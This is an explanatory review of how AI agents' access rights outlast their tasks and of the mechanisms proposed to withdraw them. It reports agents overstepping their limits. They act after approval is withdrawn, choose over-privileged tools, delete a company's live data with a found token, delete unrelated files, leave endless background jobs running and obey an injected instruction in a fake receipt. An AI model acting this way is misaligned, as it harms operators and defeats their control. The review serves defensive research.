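Agents make the choice harder because they do so many kinds of work. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) notes that coding agents often need to change code, run commands, install packages and connect to build systems, and that some also get access to cloud services. Even an agent given only the access it needs therefore has broad access. Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences rely on the AI model's own judgement, and they list enforceable limits on agents' authority among the field's open problems.

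### Outages and automatic renewal

When a needed credential expires, everything that depends on it stops at the same moment. Suppose a company has 1,000 web certificates, renews them by hand on the last possible day and forgets 1% of renewals. It would have about nine outages a year with 398-day certificates and about 78 with 47-day certificates. Akamai's *TLS certificate lifecycles white paper* similarly estimates a ninefold increase in work. Akamai sells related services, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

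The Taiwanese certificate authority TWCA abstained from the vote. In a statement quoted in AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, it warned that the rule might make some websites less secure, because those that fail to automate renewal might give up encryption altogether. Browsers show only a mild warning for an unencrypted site, but when a certificate has expired they show a page telling visitors to stay away.

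Operators who fear outages can choose long expiry periods or automate renewal. Microsoft's history shows the danger of long periods. It stopped replacing consumer keys because of an outage during a manual replacement, while its login system for businesses already replaced keys automatically. The CA/Browser Forum expects shorter certificate lifetimes to encourage such automation, which it counts as a side benefit.

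Automation prevents the outages but, as the renewal formula showed, access never ends if a program renews it without checking that anyone still needs it. A company can avoid this by setting two expiry periods. The scheduling assistant could renew its access token automatically every hour, while the consent behind it ends after 90 days unless the saleswoman confirms it. The hourly limit shortens the useful life of a stolen access token, and the 90-day limit ends connections that people have forgotten. She would get four requests a year for each connected program, so with 30 programs she would get about ten a month and might soon start approving them without reading them.

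## What survives when a session or sandbox is discarded?

Deleting a sandbox removes everything the agent left inside it, needed or not, but not the accounts, keys, messages and code the agent created elsewhere. Some of these give lasting access, so permanent access rights can accumulate even if an organisation ends every session on time.

### From a clean image to deletion

A disposable sandbox starts from a *base image*, a stored copy of an operating system with common tools installed. Whoever requests the sandbox sets how much computing power it may use, which parts of the network it can reach and how long it may exist. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes these steps for sandboxes used in training AI agents. While the agent works, a program it installs in one step is still there in the next, as on an ordinary computer. When the task ends or the time runs out, the system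 stops the sandbox and reclaims its resources. The time limit is mainly meant to stop abandoned sessions from tying up machines, but it also ends any leftover access.

Commercial sandboxes work in much the same way. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, each user session gets its own small virtual machine, and AWS wipes the memory afterwards. A session ends after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total, and AWS starts a new machine if a later request uses the same session ID. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* describes a similar arrangement for a coding agent.

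For anything that exists only in the sandbox, deletion has a catch rate of 100%.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows what can build up when an agent's machine is not deleted. The researchers gave agents continuously running virtual machines with permanent storage. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a timestamp in a file up to date and watch for it going stale. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another test, the researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, and one of them scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. Deleting the machines after each task would have ended the scripts and the scheduled job.

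### What deletion doesn't reach

| What the agent did | What deletion removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Changed and merged code | The working copy | The merged code in the shared repository |
| Started programs | Those running in the sandbox | Cloud servers that it started elsewhere |
| Used a password or key | The sandbox's copy | The password or key itself, and copies elsewhere |
| Created an account | Login details saved in the sandbox | The account, with its rights and keys |
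| Sent a message | The draft | The recipient's copy |
| Took notes for next time | Notes saved only in the sandbox | Notes in an outside memory store |

Operators can keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, the user's GitHub credentials never enter the sandbox in sessions that Anthropic hosts. A separate server adds them to the agent's requests on the way to GitHub. The agent therefore cannot copy or leak the credentials, but it can still send code to GitHub, where the code remains after the session.

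A further action, such as refunding a payment, can reverse some outside effects, but few research systems provide for this. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of its 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's state. Rolling back the sandbox alone can make things worse. If an agent makes a payment and the operator then restores the sandbox to an earlier state, the restored agent has no record of the payment. It may write a slightly different request, which the bank treats as new. To prevent a second payment, the operator needs a log of outside actions that the restoration doesn't erase.

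All this assumes that the sandbox isolates the agent as intended. A flaw could let the agent leave things behind on the host computer too.

### A one-hour session and a permanent account

Suppose a company asks an agent to set up a nightly sales report in Google's cloud. The company starts a sandbox and gives the agent an access token that lasts an hour, the default at Google Cloud. Because the report has to run unattended, the agent creates a *service account*, an account for software, and lets it read the sales database. It also creates a key for the account and installs it on the server that will produce the report. An hour later, the token expires and the company deletes the sandbox.

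| | At 9:55 | At 10:40 | At 11:05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's token | Doesn't exist | Valid | Expired |
| The sandbox | Doesn't exist | Running | Deleted |
| The new account's right to read sales data | Doesn't exist | Active | Active |
| The new account's key | Doesn't exist | Valid | Valid until somebody deletes it |

The session ended as planned, but it left the company with one more account that has standing access to its sales data. By default, the account's key never expires. The access is justified while people want the report, but if they stop reading it, the account will keep collecting sales figures every night. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing service account keys* describes a tool that finds service accounts unused for 90 days, but the tool wouldn't flag this account because it is used every night.

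Leftovers of this kind soon outnumber the running sessions. If the company runs 100 one-hour sessions a day, about four are running at once. If one session in 100 leaves a permanent account behind, there are more leftover accounts than running sessions after five days, and 365 leftover accounts after a year. A security team that looked only at sessions would miss this growth, because the number running would stay at about four.

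Google's credentials service prevents anyone from using a service account's short-lived token to create another access token for the same account, because a thief could otherwise keep renewing a stolen token forever. An agent with the necessary rights can still create a different account, which is a normal administrative task.

The company could forbid the creation of keys, or make new keys expire after a set period, such as 24 hours or seven days. But Google advises against expiry dates for keys in production systems, and lets keys last indefinitely by default, because a key that expires unexpectedly can cause an outage. It recommends rotating keys instead, which leaves the access in place. The company could also attach the service account directly to the server, which would then get short-lived tokens automatically. The server would no longer need a key, but the account would still have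 standing access to the sales data.

The most reliable fix is to bar the agent from creating accounts and have a person create this one. The company would lose some convenience, but at least someone would know the account exists.

### Revoking what followed from a grant

Ideally, when the company ended the agent's authority, everything that depended on it would end too. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes a way to do this in System R, an IBM database in which the creator of a table could let other users read or change it and could also let them pass those rights on.

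Suppose A creates a table and grants B the right to read it, and B grants the same right to C. A then revokes B's right. Griffiths and Wade's rule is that a revocation should leave the system as if the revoked grant "had never occurred". Without A's grant, B could not have passed the right on, so C loses it too, as does anyone who got it from C. This is called *recursive revocation*.

C should keep the right if she also got it from somebody whose own right doesn't depend on B's. The database therefore has to record who made each grant. It also has to record when each was made, because grants can run in a circle. Suppose A grants the right to B at time 5, B grants it to C at time 10, and C grants it back to B at time 15. When A revokes the first grant, B still seems to have the right from C, and C from B, although neither can now trace it to A.

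The database can detect the circle by comparing times. B's only remaining right dates from time 15, so it can't have allowed B to make a grant at time 10. The database therefore removes C's right, and then the right that C gave back to B.

Griffiths and Wade's system handled repeated grants wrongly, an error the computer scientist Ronald Fagin corrected in 1978. Suppose B gets an access right from D at time 5 and grants it to C at time 10. A then grants B the right directly at time 20, and B repeats the grant to C at time 30. The original system ignored the repeat and kept only the entry for time 10. If D revokes the grant to B, B's remaining right dates from time 20, which is too late to support a grant at time 10, so C loses access. But if D had never made the grant, B's repeat at time 30 would still have been valid, so C should keep the right. Fagin's version stores every grant, including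 repeats.

Organisations don't always want revocation to spread. If a manager leaves, the staff she gave access to usually still need it, and if the nightly report's account ended with the agent's session, the report would never run. In *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997) added a type of revocation that leaves in place any access the person had given to others. Somebody then has to choose between the two types, which again requires working out what access people still need.

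Griffiths and Wade also proposed optional labels for grants. If A grants B a right under a label and B passes it to C under the same label, C loses the labelled right when A revokes the grant, even if B has the same right from another source. A company could similarly label everything an agent creates with the session's number, then delete the labelled items when the session ends, except those that a named person has agreed to take over.

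Recursive revocation works in a database because one system records all the grants in a single order. Purdue University's lecture slides *The Griffith-Wade Scheme* describe the mechanism as essentially unchanged in later database systems. An agent's grants may be spread across a cloud provider, a code repository and a chat service, each with its own records. If the agent adds a key to the repository, the repository's log may show which user added it, but not that the user's authority came from a session elsewhere. When the session ends, no service has a complete list of what to revoke.

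Even within one database, revoking access can't take back information. Griffiths and Wade explicitly excluded the case where an authorised user copies data into a table that others can read.

### Approvals that lapse before the action

System R checked a user's rights to a table once per transaction (a group of commands that the database treats as a unit). Revoking a right after that check had no effect until the transaction ended. An agent can have a similar gap between reading an approval and acting on it. It might spend an hour preparing a software release and publish it after the owner has withdrawn permission, and the release then stays public.

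*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Each involves an action that the user's approval didn't cover or no longer covered. In 12 cases, the approval never matched the action. OpenClaw, for instance, could show the user a command with some details missing and then run the full version. In the other five, the approval was out of date, as when somebody rewrote a script after the user had approved it. The advisories show that real products have had these flaws, but not how common they are, because Santos-Grueiro selected cases that fitted this description and 13 of them concern OpenClaw.

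Santos-Grueiro also tested how five AI models behave when permission changes during a task. Each agent was told to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often the agents completed the task with an unauthorised change when nothing blocked them.

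| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because they leave out runs that its provider refused to process.

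Many of the failures without a signal weren't the agent's fault, because it couldn't have used its tools to find out that the owner had withdrawn the approval. But in 14 of the 36 runs it could have found out by rereading the records, and the four models with complete data still made unauthorised changes in 8 to 13 of those runs.

The status tool helped only agents that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12. Notices worked very well for the three strongest models, but a notice has to arrive before the agent acts. In 12 of its 15 failures with a notice, Qwen had sent the final change together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it.

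Ordinary performance tests can miss an agent acting after its permission has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro took three customer service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of agents, and withdrew permission just before the first change. Without protection, every model except Qwen made the change in all three tasks and got full marks, because the test checks only the final state of the database.

### Checking at the moment of writing

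Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service that stores the result should check permission and write the result in one indivisible step, so that nobody can withdraw approval between the two. The service accepts the write only if an approval is still valid, covers this exact action, and rests on facts that haven't changed. Any earlier steps the approval requires must also be complete, and the line of work that the action belongs to must not have been cancelled.

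A single approval has to meet all these conditions. Suppose someone approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket, and the ticket then moves to version 8. A second person approves the change for version 8 but then withdraws that approval. A careless check might combine the first approval's validity with the second approval's matching version number and let the change through, even though no valid approval covers version 8.

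Santos-Grueiro tested the check on two coding tasks. The agents fixed old bugs in a software library, ran tests and published the result to production, the version real users would get. In some runs, the owner withdrew permission for production after the agent had read that permission. Without the check, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet tried to publish 12 times after permission was withdrawn, and all 12 attempts succeeded. With the check, none succeeded, and the service still accepted all 12 publications in runs where permission remained valid.

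The check is designed to block such writes, so the perfect score mainly confirms that it was built correctly. When the owner withdrew permission silently, none of these three models looked up the status before first trying to publish. After the service refused, they published to a separate test area in 11 of 12 runs, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in the other. None looked for a forbidden way around the refusal. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing anything, so their runs provide little evidence about the check.

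The guarantee depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the policy lists every fact that matters and takes each from a trustworthy source, since the service can't check a condition that nobody wrote down. The second is that every protected action passes through the check. An agent with a second credential that lets it write directly to production, such as a key left over from an earlier session, could bypass the check.

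When one service stores the approvals and another stores the data, a single indivisible step can't easily cover both. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a *reservation*, a single-use permit for one exact action. The approval service issues it, and the data service uses it up in the same step as the write. Like the leases Gray and Cheriton described, a reservation remains valid until it expires, even if the owner revokes the approval behind it.

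That period can be very short. One test ran services on two cloud machines, with 16 processes writing to separate targets. Almost 97% of writes finished within a limit of a tenth of a second, and all finished within a second. When the processes competed to change the same item, only one in 16 succeeded, whatever the limit, because the first change made the other reservations out of date.

The check would not have prevented the leftover account in the sales report example, because the agent had permission to create it at the time. To limit how long the account's access lasts, the approval would have to specify a duration, for instance by allowing only a key that expires after seven days.

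### The price of forgetting

An organisation could delete the sandbox and also give the agent no memory of earlier sessions. But an agent that loses what it has learned, as in the example from Christodorescu and colleagues, has to explore the same code and ask the same questions again. *Always-On Agents* lists less repeated work and adapting to a particular user among the main benefits of lasting memory.

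Restarting is especially laborious with a team of agents. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes teams in Claude Code, where a lead agent directs several others. When the session stops, the other agents disappear, along with their coordination and anything held only in their working memory. The user can resume the lead, but it may try to message teammates that no longer exist. Recent versions keep the task list on the user's computer, so the record of remaining work isn't lost.

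Operators respond by adding storage that outlasts the sandbox. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports managed session storage* (2026) announced a trial version that keeps up to a gigabyte of files per session for 14 idle days, although the machine itself shuts down after 15 idle minutes. Only the same session can use the files, but any key the agent saved among them also survives.

Anything that survives can influence later sessions, even if it contains no credentials. *Always-On Agents* describes how an agent can gradually come to treat a stored preference for fast checkout as permission to skip the confirmation before a purchase. The stored preference makes no difference if the shop itself requires confirmation, but if the agent decides when to ask, the preference works much like a new access right that no access review would list.

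People other than the agent's owner can add to this memory. In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher who wasn't the owner asked two agents to remember all their conversations with her. Without telling its owner, each agent created a file that grew with every exchange.

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests what a session passes on by running two sessions in the same sandbox and withholding the first conversation from the second, so that only saved files can carry a claim across. It checks whether the claim ended up in the user's profile, the agent's general memory or a reusable procedure that the agent wrote for itself. Someone who wants an agent to forget something has to check all three.

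It helps to decide in advance where lasting information may go. *TenonAgent* (2026) keeps it in designated folders and rebuilds everything else from the base image. The system does this to save computer memory, but doing so would also give a reviewer a short list of places to inspect. However, if a later step needs a program that the agent left running in the background, the system keeps the whole sandbox alive.

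*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two kinds of agent. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task it starts a temporary agent, which receives only the information it needs and ends when the task is done. If the temporary agent follows a malicious instruction from a website, the instruction normally disappears when that agent ends. But the temporary agent still has to pass its results to the permanent agent, so a filter checks them first. An instruction that gets past the filter could end up in long-term memory, and deleting the temporary agent would not remove it from there.

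## Can an AI agent's authority be withdrawn as soon as each step is done?

An agent's authority is the set of access rights it can use at a given moment. Software can reduce that set after every step if it has a record of which rights each step needs. In a small test where researchers supplied this information, the software made no mistakes. Nobody has shown that a system can reliably determine which rights each step needs by itself. The systems that come closest withdraw rights at the end of a subtask or a whole task, and they also block some legitimate work.

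### Authority that operators hand over

Much of an agent's excess authority comes from its operator before work begins. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) points out that an installed coding agent inherits its operator's files, credentials and network access without anyone granting each one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests this happens because agents are valuable for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

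*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) gives figures for an invented company with six departments. Noyan weighted each of 15 access rights from 1 to 3 by how dangerous it was, for a total of 31. An agent limited to its department's rights would hold a total weight of about 22 on average. A program that chose rights separately for each task cut this to about 5, though it sometimes removed too much. For the average task, then, roughly three-quarters of the department's access, by weight, was excess.

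### Authority that agents choose to use

Agents also choose powerful tools when weaker ones would do. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 AI models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful, and any one of them could complete it. One task was to change an employee's manager in the company's records. The ordinary tools made the change through the personnel system, which checks it and notifies people. The more powerful ones wrote directly to the database, skipped the checks or changed every company directory at once.

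To test how agents respond to failed tool calls, the researchers made the first call to each ordinary tool return a temporary error, such as a maintenance message. A second call would have worked. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one to try. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks, and the worst, Qwen3-8B, did it in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

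Most of these choices followed an error. Of the 53 that GPT-5.2 made, 5 came before it had tried an ordinary tool, 13 after one had failed, and 35 after two had. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the tasks on eight models in October 2026 and found the same pattern (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). Two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in only 6% to 8% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but made over-privileged choices in 57% and 63% with the errors.

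The rerun also showed that the standard count of over-privileged choices can mislead. Kimi K2.5 made such a choice in 18.0% of tasks but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then turned to a powerful one. The count doesn't treat that as over-privileged, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of tasks, but it completed just 19.9%, because it usually stopped after three errors and reported the problem. Many owners would prefer an unfinished task to a needless change made with master credentials.

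Telling agents about the danger helps somewhat. Parkinson and colleagues added a label to each tool's description, giving its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels alone mostly led models to try more of the ordinary tools before using a powerful one. Combined with an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after errors, the labels raised the share of tasks that Qwen3.5-397B completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. The model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks.

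Training an agent to refuse harmful requests doesn't stop it from choosing tools with more privilege than it needs, either. When Yang and colleagues tested such training on Qwen2.5-7B, the model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27%.

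All these tasks were simulated, and the models were older than those in Santos-Grueiro's tests of withdrawn approvals. The results also show agents using authority they already had rather than acquiring more. But they are a good reason to withdraw powerful rights rather than trust agents not to use them.

### Authority that agents find

Sometimes an agent uses authority that nobody meant to give it. NHI Mgmt Group's *coding agent sandboxing does not solve authority isolation* describes an agent that found an access token in the code of the company PocketOS and used it to delete the company's live data and backups in nine seconds. The token gave far more access than it should have. Withdrawing the agent's own rights after each step wouldn't have helped, because the token wasn't among the rights it had been given.

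*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that go beyond a harmless request with no attacker involved. They may delete unrelated files, wipe an old backup of credentials or rewrite settings that the user never mentioned. Anthropic built a classifier that judges an agent's actions before they run. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), it missed 17% of 52 such actions, or about nine. The actions were hand-picked, so this figure measures how often the classifier misses an overeager action, not how often agents take one.

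### Counting what each step leaves behind

The exposure count in CreepScope, which gave scores of 6, 3 and 0 for reading a file, changing a setting and sending a message, can be written as

exposure = Σ |A(t) \ P(t)|

Here A(t) is the set of rights the agent can use at step t, P(t) is the set that step t needs, and the bars denote the number of rights in A(t) but not in P(t). The sum is over all steps.

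Yu and colleagues split this total by why each right is unneeded. A right is *early* if the agent will need it for a later step, *stale* if the agent has already used it for the last time, and *never needed* if no step requires it.

Suppose the agent in the example gets all three rights at the start. It can change the setting and send messages while it is reading the file, and it can send messages while it is changing the setting, which makes three cases of a right held too early. It can also read the file during the second and third steps and change the setting during the third, which makes three cases of a stale right. Granting each right only when the agent needs it prevents the early cases but not the stale ones. Only the stale cases are privilege creep, and removing them requires withdrawing each right when its step is done.

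Yu and colleagues then calculated the count for 12 invented workflows in file storage, communication and cloud administration, each with four to seven steps. The table shows the averages.

| Policy | Early | Stale | Never needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every right in the field of work, for the whole task | 13 | 13 | 91.33 | 117.33 |
| Only the task's rights, for the whole task | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
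| Each right granted when needed, then kept | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Each right ends with its step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving from the first policy to the third would cut an organisation's total by 89%, which is a great improvement, but it would not remove any privilege creep.

The average stale count of 13 follows from the design of the workflows. Every step needs one right that no other step needs, so an agent that keeps its rights has one stale right at the second step, two at the third and so on. Over n steps that adds up to n(n − 1)/2, which gives 6, 10, 15 and 21 for workflows of four, five, six and seven steps, an average of 13. By the same formula, a 100-step task would have a stale count of 4,950. Real agents use many rights repeatedly, so their counts would grow more slowly, but withdrawing rights during the task would still help most when tasks are long.

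The zero in the last row is also by design. Yu and colleagues wrote down in advance which right each step needed, and the policy granted exactly that. They present the zero as a best case against which to compare real systems, because the policy relied on an *oracle*, a source of perfect answers.

They also ran one live test, in which a small model, Qwen2 7B, handled simulated email. It had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In half of the 24 runs, a fake delivery receipt arrived after the reply had gone out, with an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. The agent tried to obey all 12 times. Under the three policies that left the right to send in place, all nine attempts succeeded. When that right ended as soon as the reply was sent, all three attempts failed, and the agent went on to archive the original. It completed the required steps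 in all 24 runs.

This shows that withdrawal can stop an attack without spoiling the task, but the test covered only one workflow and one attack, and its three repetitions gave identical results. The timing also favoured the defence, because the malicious instruction arrived after the agent had last needed the right to send. If the instruction had been in the original message, the agent might have sent its one permitted reply to the wrong person. Withdrawing a right after a step doesn't protect the step itself unless the right also specifies the recipient.

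### Withdrawal at the end of a subtask

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests PORTICO, a system that uses a contract somebody writes before the task begins, rather than an oracle for each step. The contract lists the rights the agent starts with, the extra rights it may request, the events that end those extra rights, and what is forbidden throughout the task.

In the main example, a coding agent has to add a time limit to one file of a program and then carry the change over to a second. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it reaches the second file, it requests access, and PORTICO checks the contract and issues a *handle*, a reference that works only for that file and that type of operation. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the agent's visible list of tools. If the agent tries the old handle, PORTICO refuses. The agent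 can never read the project's packaging notes, whatever reason it gives, because the contract forbids it.

To tell when the agent has finished, PORTICO runs the tests itself or takes a signal from the software that manages the workflow, rather than relying on the agent to say so. An expired right reopens only after a new event from a trusted source, such as the start of another phase of work or a person's approval, and not because the agent explains why it wants the right back.

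To isolate the effect of withdrawal, Santos-Grueiro built a second version of PORTICO that granted the same rights at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after its access should have ended. Both versions completed all ten tasks, but PORTICO refused every late attempt, while the other version allowed them all. In six further cases, the agent received a malicious instruction to use an old right to write a file, tamper with the project's version history or contact an outside server. PORTICO stopped all six, and the version without withdrawal stopped none. As with CreepScope, the attempts were built into the test, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often agents would misuse old rights.

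In the main set of coding tasks, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools. It kept to the contract in every run with PORTICO and in 92% with the fixed list. The compliance comparison favours PORTICO, because runs were scored against the same contract that PORTICO enforces. PORTICO's completion rate depended largely on letting the agent request extra rights. With only its starting rights, the agent completed 21% of runs.

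Tests on real software projects give the best indication of how often withdrawing access stops an agent from finishing its work. In one set of 14 tasks, PORTICO and all the systems compared with it completed every task. In a supplementary set of 42 combinations of task and model, PORTICO succeeded in 31, while a version that never withdrew rights succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that ended access too early or offered no way to regain it, and to models that didn't request access again. Santos-Grueiro gives no overall rate of wrongful refusals, so the loss of 11 successes out of 42 is the nearest substitute. That is a large loss, but better contracts could reduce it.

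The contracts also take work to write. Eight templates covered all 70 tasks, and they fitted 35 of 36 tasks in a test on tasks set aside beforehand. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long a contract takes to write or whether two people would write the same one. PORTICO withdraws rights when a subtask ends, which may be many steps after the agent last used them. A contract could name more closing events, but each added event could cut the agent off too soon.

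### Rights chosen from the task description

Noyan's system chooses an agent's rights from the task description, without needing a contract for each task. Before the agent starts, a small language model called RoBERTa-large reads the description and estimates how likely the task is to need each of the 15 rights. The system grants each right whose likelihood passes a threshold, which is higher for more dangerous rights, and then removes any outside the department's limit. Training the model takes about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. The agent can't influence the decision once it is at work, but someone could by tampering with the task description beforehand.

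Noyan trained the model on 500 invented tasks and tested it on another 100. Compared with granting all 15 rights, the system removed 84.4% of the rights by weight, while the department limits alone removed 27.9%. These percentages include rights the tasks needed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. The model withheld at least one needed right in 21% of the test tasks, or 23% with the department limits added. Noyan didn't run any agents on the tasks, but agents could have finished at most 77% of the tasks without being granted more access.

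Noyan also tried other thresholds and a larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The last column of the table gives the average weight of unneeded rights granted per task.

| Model and threshold | Tasks denied a needed right | Unneeded rights granted, by weight |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, strictest | 27% | 0.42 |
| RoBERTa, recommended | 21% | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa, most permissive | 16% | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku, medium | 11% | 1.12 |
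| Claude Haiku, most permissive | 10% | 2.88 |

Each step down the table reduces wrongful denials but increases excess access. Going from Haiku's medium setting to its most permissive one more than doubles the excess, while preventing wrongful denials in only one more task in 100. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system must deny needed rights in fewer than 10% of tasks, and no setting achieved that.

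Noyan argues that a better model might not help much because some of the rights are too coarse. At the recommended setting, the right to read databases made up 34% of the excess by weight. This right covers both harmless tables and customers' personal data, so even a model that correctly predicts that a task needs a harmless table must grant access to both or neither. Splitting the right in two would fix this but give the model more rights to predict.

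Dangerous combinations of rights are even harder to handle. An agent that can read an uploaded file and also contact outside websites could leak the file, so one of Noyan's rules removes web access from any agent that has both rights. When Noyan applied this rule to the department limits without the model's help, it blocked 28 of the data department's 90 tasks. None of the 28 needed to read an uploaded file, but every agent in the company had the right to read one, so the rule always applied. Noyan suggests refusing one right only after an agent has used the other, but nobody has tested this yet.

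In CreepScope's terms, this system removes most of the rights that a task never needs but does not remove early or stale rights. An agent that needs a database only for its first query can still read it an hour later, while processing a web page written by a stranger.

### Leases that protect other agents' work

*LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses leases to keep agents from destroying one another's work. Suppose one agent is running a web server on a computer and a second agent needs to start another on the same network port. The second agent may well have the right to shut down any program on the machine, including the first server. LeaseGuard records that the first task is using the port and checks that its server is still working. Unless the second agent has specific permission to displace that task, LeaseGuard then blocks the shutdown and offers another port.

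LeaseGuard limits what an agent can do with its authority while somebody else depends on the same resource. The newcomer keeps all its rights throughout, so LeaseGuard doesn't withdraw authority after a step.

Zhu and colleagues tested LeaseGuard on 60 such conflicts with two very small models. When told only to preserve other tasks, the models destroyed them in 73.3% of runs, but with LeaseGuard they destroyed none. The newcomers completed their own tasks in 110 of 120 runs with LeaseGuard, compared with 114 with the instruction alone. A simple ban on destructive operations protected the other tasks equally well, but the newcomers then completed their own tasks in only 13 runs. In a separate scripted test of matching situations without a conflict, LeaseGuard allowed every action.

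LeaseGuard did so well partly because it has an easier task than PORTICO or Noyan's system. It can check whether a server is running, but a program can't simply look up whether an agent will need a file again.

Even so, LeaseGuard failed when a healthy task missed the deadline for renewing its lease. It treated the resource as free and let the newcomer destroy the task. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a lease should end only when there is evidence that the task has stopped. The same applies to an agent's own rights, since a ten-minute right will expire before an eleven-minute job is done. PORTICO's passing tests are better evidence than elapsed time that the work is done, but many tasks have no such test.

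### Predicting what the next step needs

An alternative to an oracle is to ask an AI model what a task will need. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* with 120 realistic command-line tasks. Given the instruction and the computer's files, each model had to list which files an agent should be able to read, change or run. The researchers then tested whether the task could succeed with those rights and whether an attack could too.

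Leading models often left out rights that the task needed and, in the same list, granted unneeded or sensitive ones. A stricter or more generous setting can't correct both errors at once. Letting the models reason for longer only made each one more consistent in its own type of mistake. Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model first simulate the task and list everything it might need, then check whether each right was justified. This reduced successful attacks for every model tested, and for models that had been too strict, it raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8%.

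These predictions each covered a whole task. Predicting each step separately creates many more chances to be wrong. If a system wrongly denies a right at 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, a 50-step task has about a 60% chance of finishing without a wrongful denial (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), and a 100-step task has about a 37% chance.

A system that granted whatever rights the agent's next action required, and withdrew them afterwards, would protect very little, like a just-in-time system whose rule approves every request. The email agent that obeyed the fake receipt would have received the right it needed to write to the outside address. The system therefore can't avoid prediction, because it has to judge whether the task calls for a step as well as which rights the step requires.

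That is why PORTICO treats an agent's request only as a reason to consult the contract. The contract's author has to foresee which extra rights could be legitimate and when each should end, but not the order of the steps. If no rule covers a request, a person can decide, as long as people can keep up with the number of requests.

A wrongful denial may also make an agent's behaviour worse. In tests by Yang and colleagues, many models switched straight to more powerful tools after temporary errors. Those errors had nothing to do with permissions, and nobody has tested whether a refusal has the same effect. If it does, an agent that loses a right too early may ask for a much broader one, and an overworked approver may grant it.

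### When there is no single smallest set of rights

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that a task may have no unique smallest set of rights, even if how the agent will do it can be predicted perfectly. This is because of the tables in which software vendors list which rights permit which operations.

Suppose an agent has to read one sales report, and the company's document service accepts either of two rights. One lets the agent read everything in the sales folder, and the other lets it read every report in the company. Neither right includes the other, because the folder also holds contracts and the company also has reports on staff pay. Both are as small as possible, because an agent with only one of them couldn't give it up and still do the task. Which is safer depends on whether the company worries more about its contracts or its pay data.

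Yan and colleagues had already noted that an instruction alone doesn't determine which rights a task needs, because different agents may do the task differently. The finding in *Incomparable Minima* is stronger because it applies even after the agent has settled on a method. A system that waits until the next operation is certain before granting rights would still have to choose between the folder and the reports.

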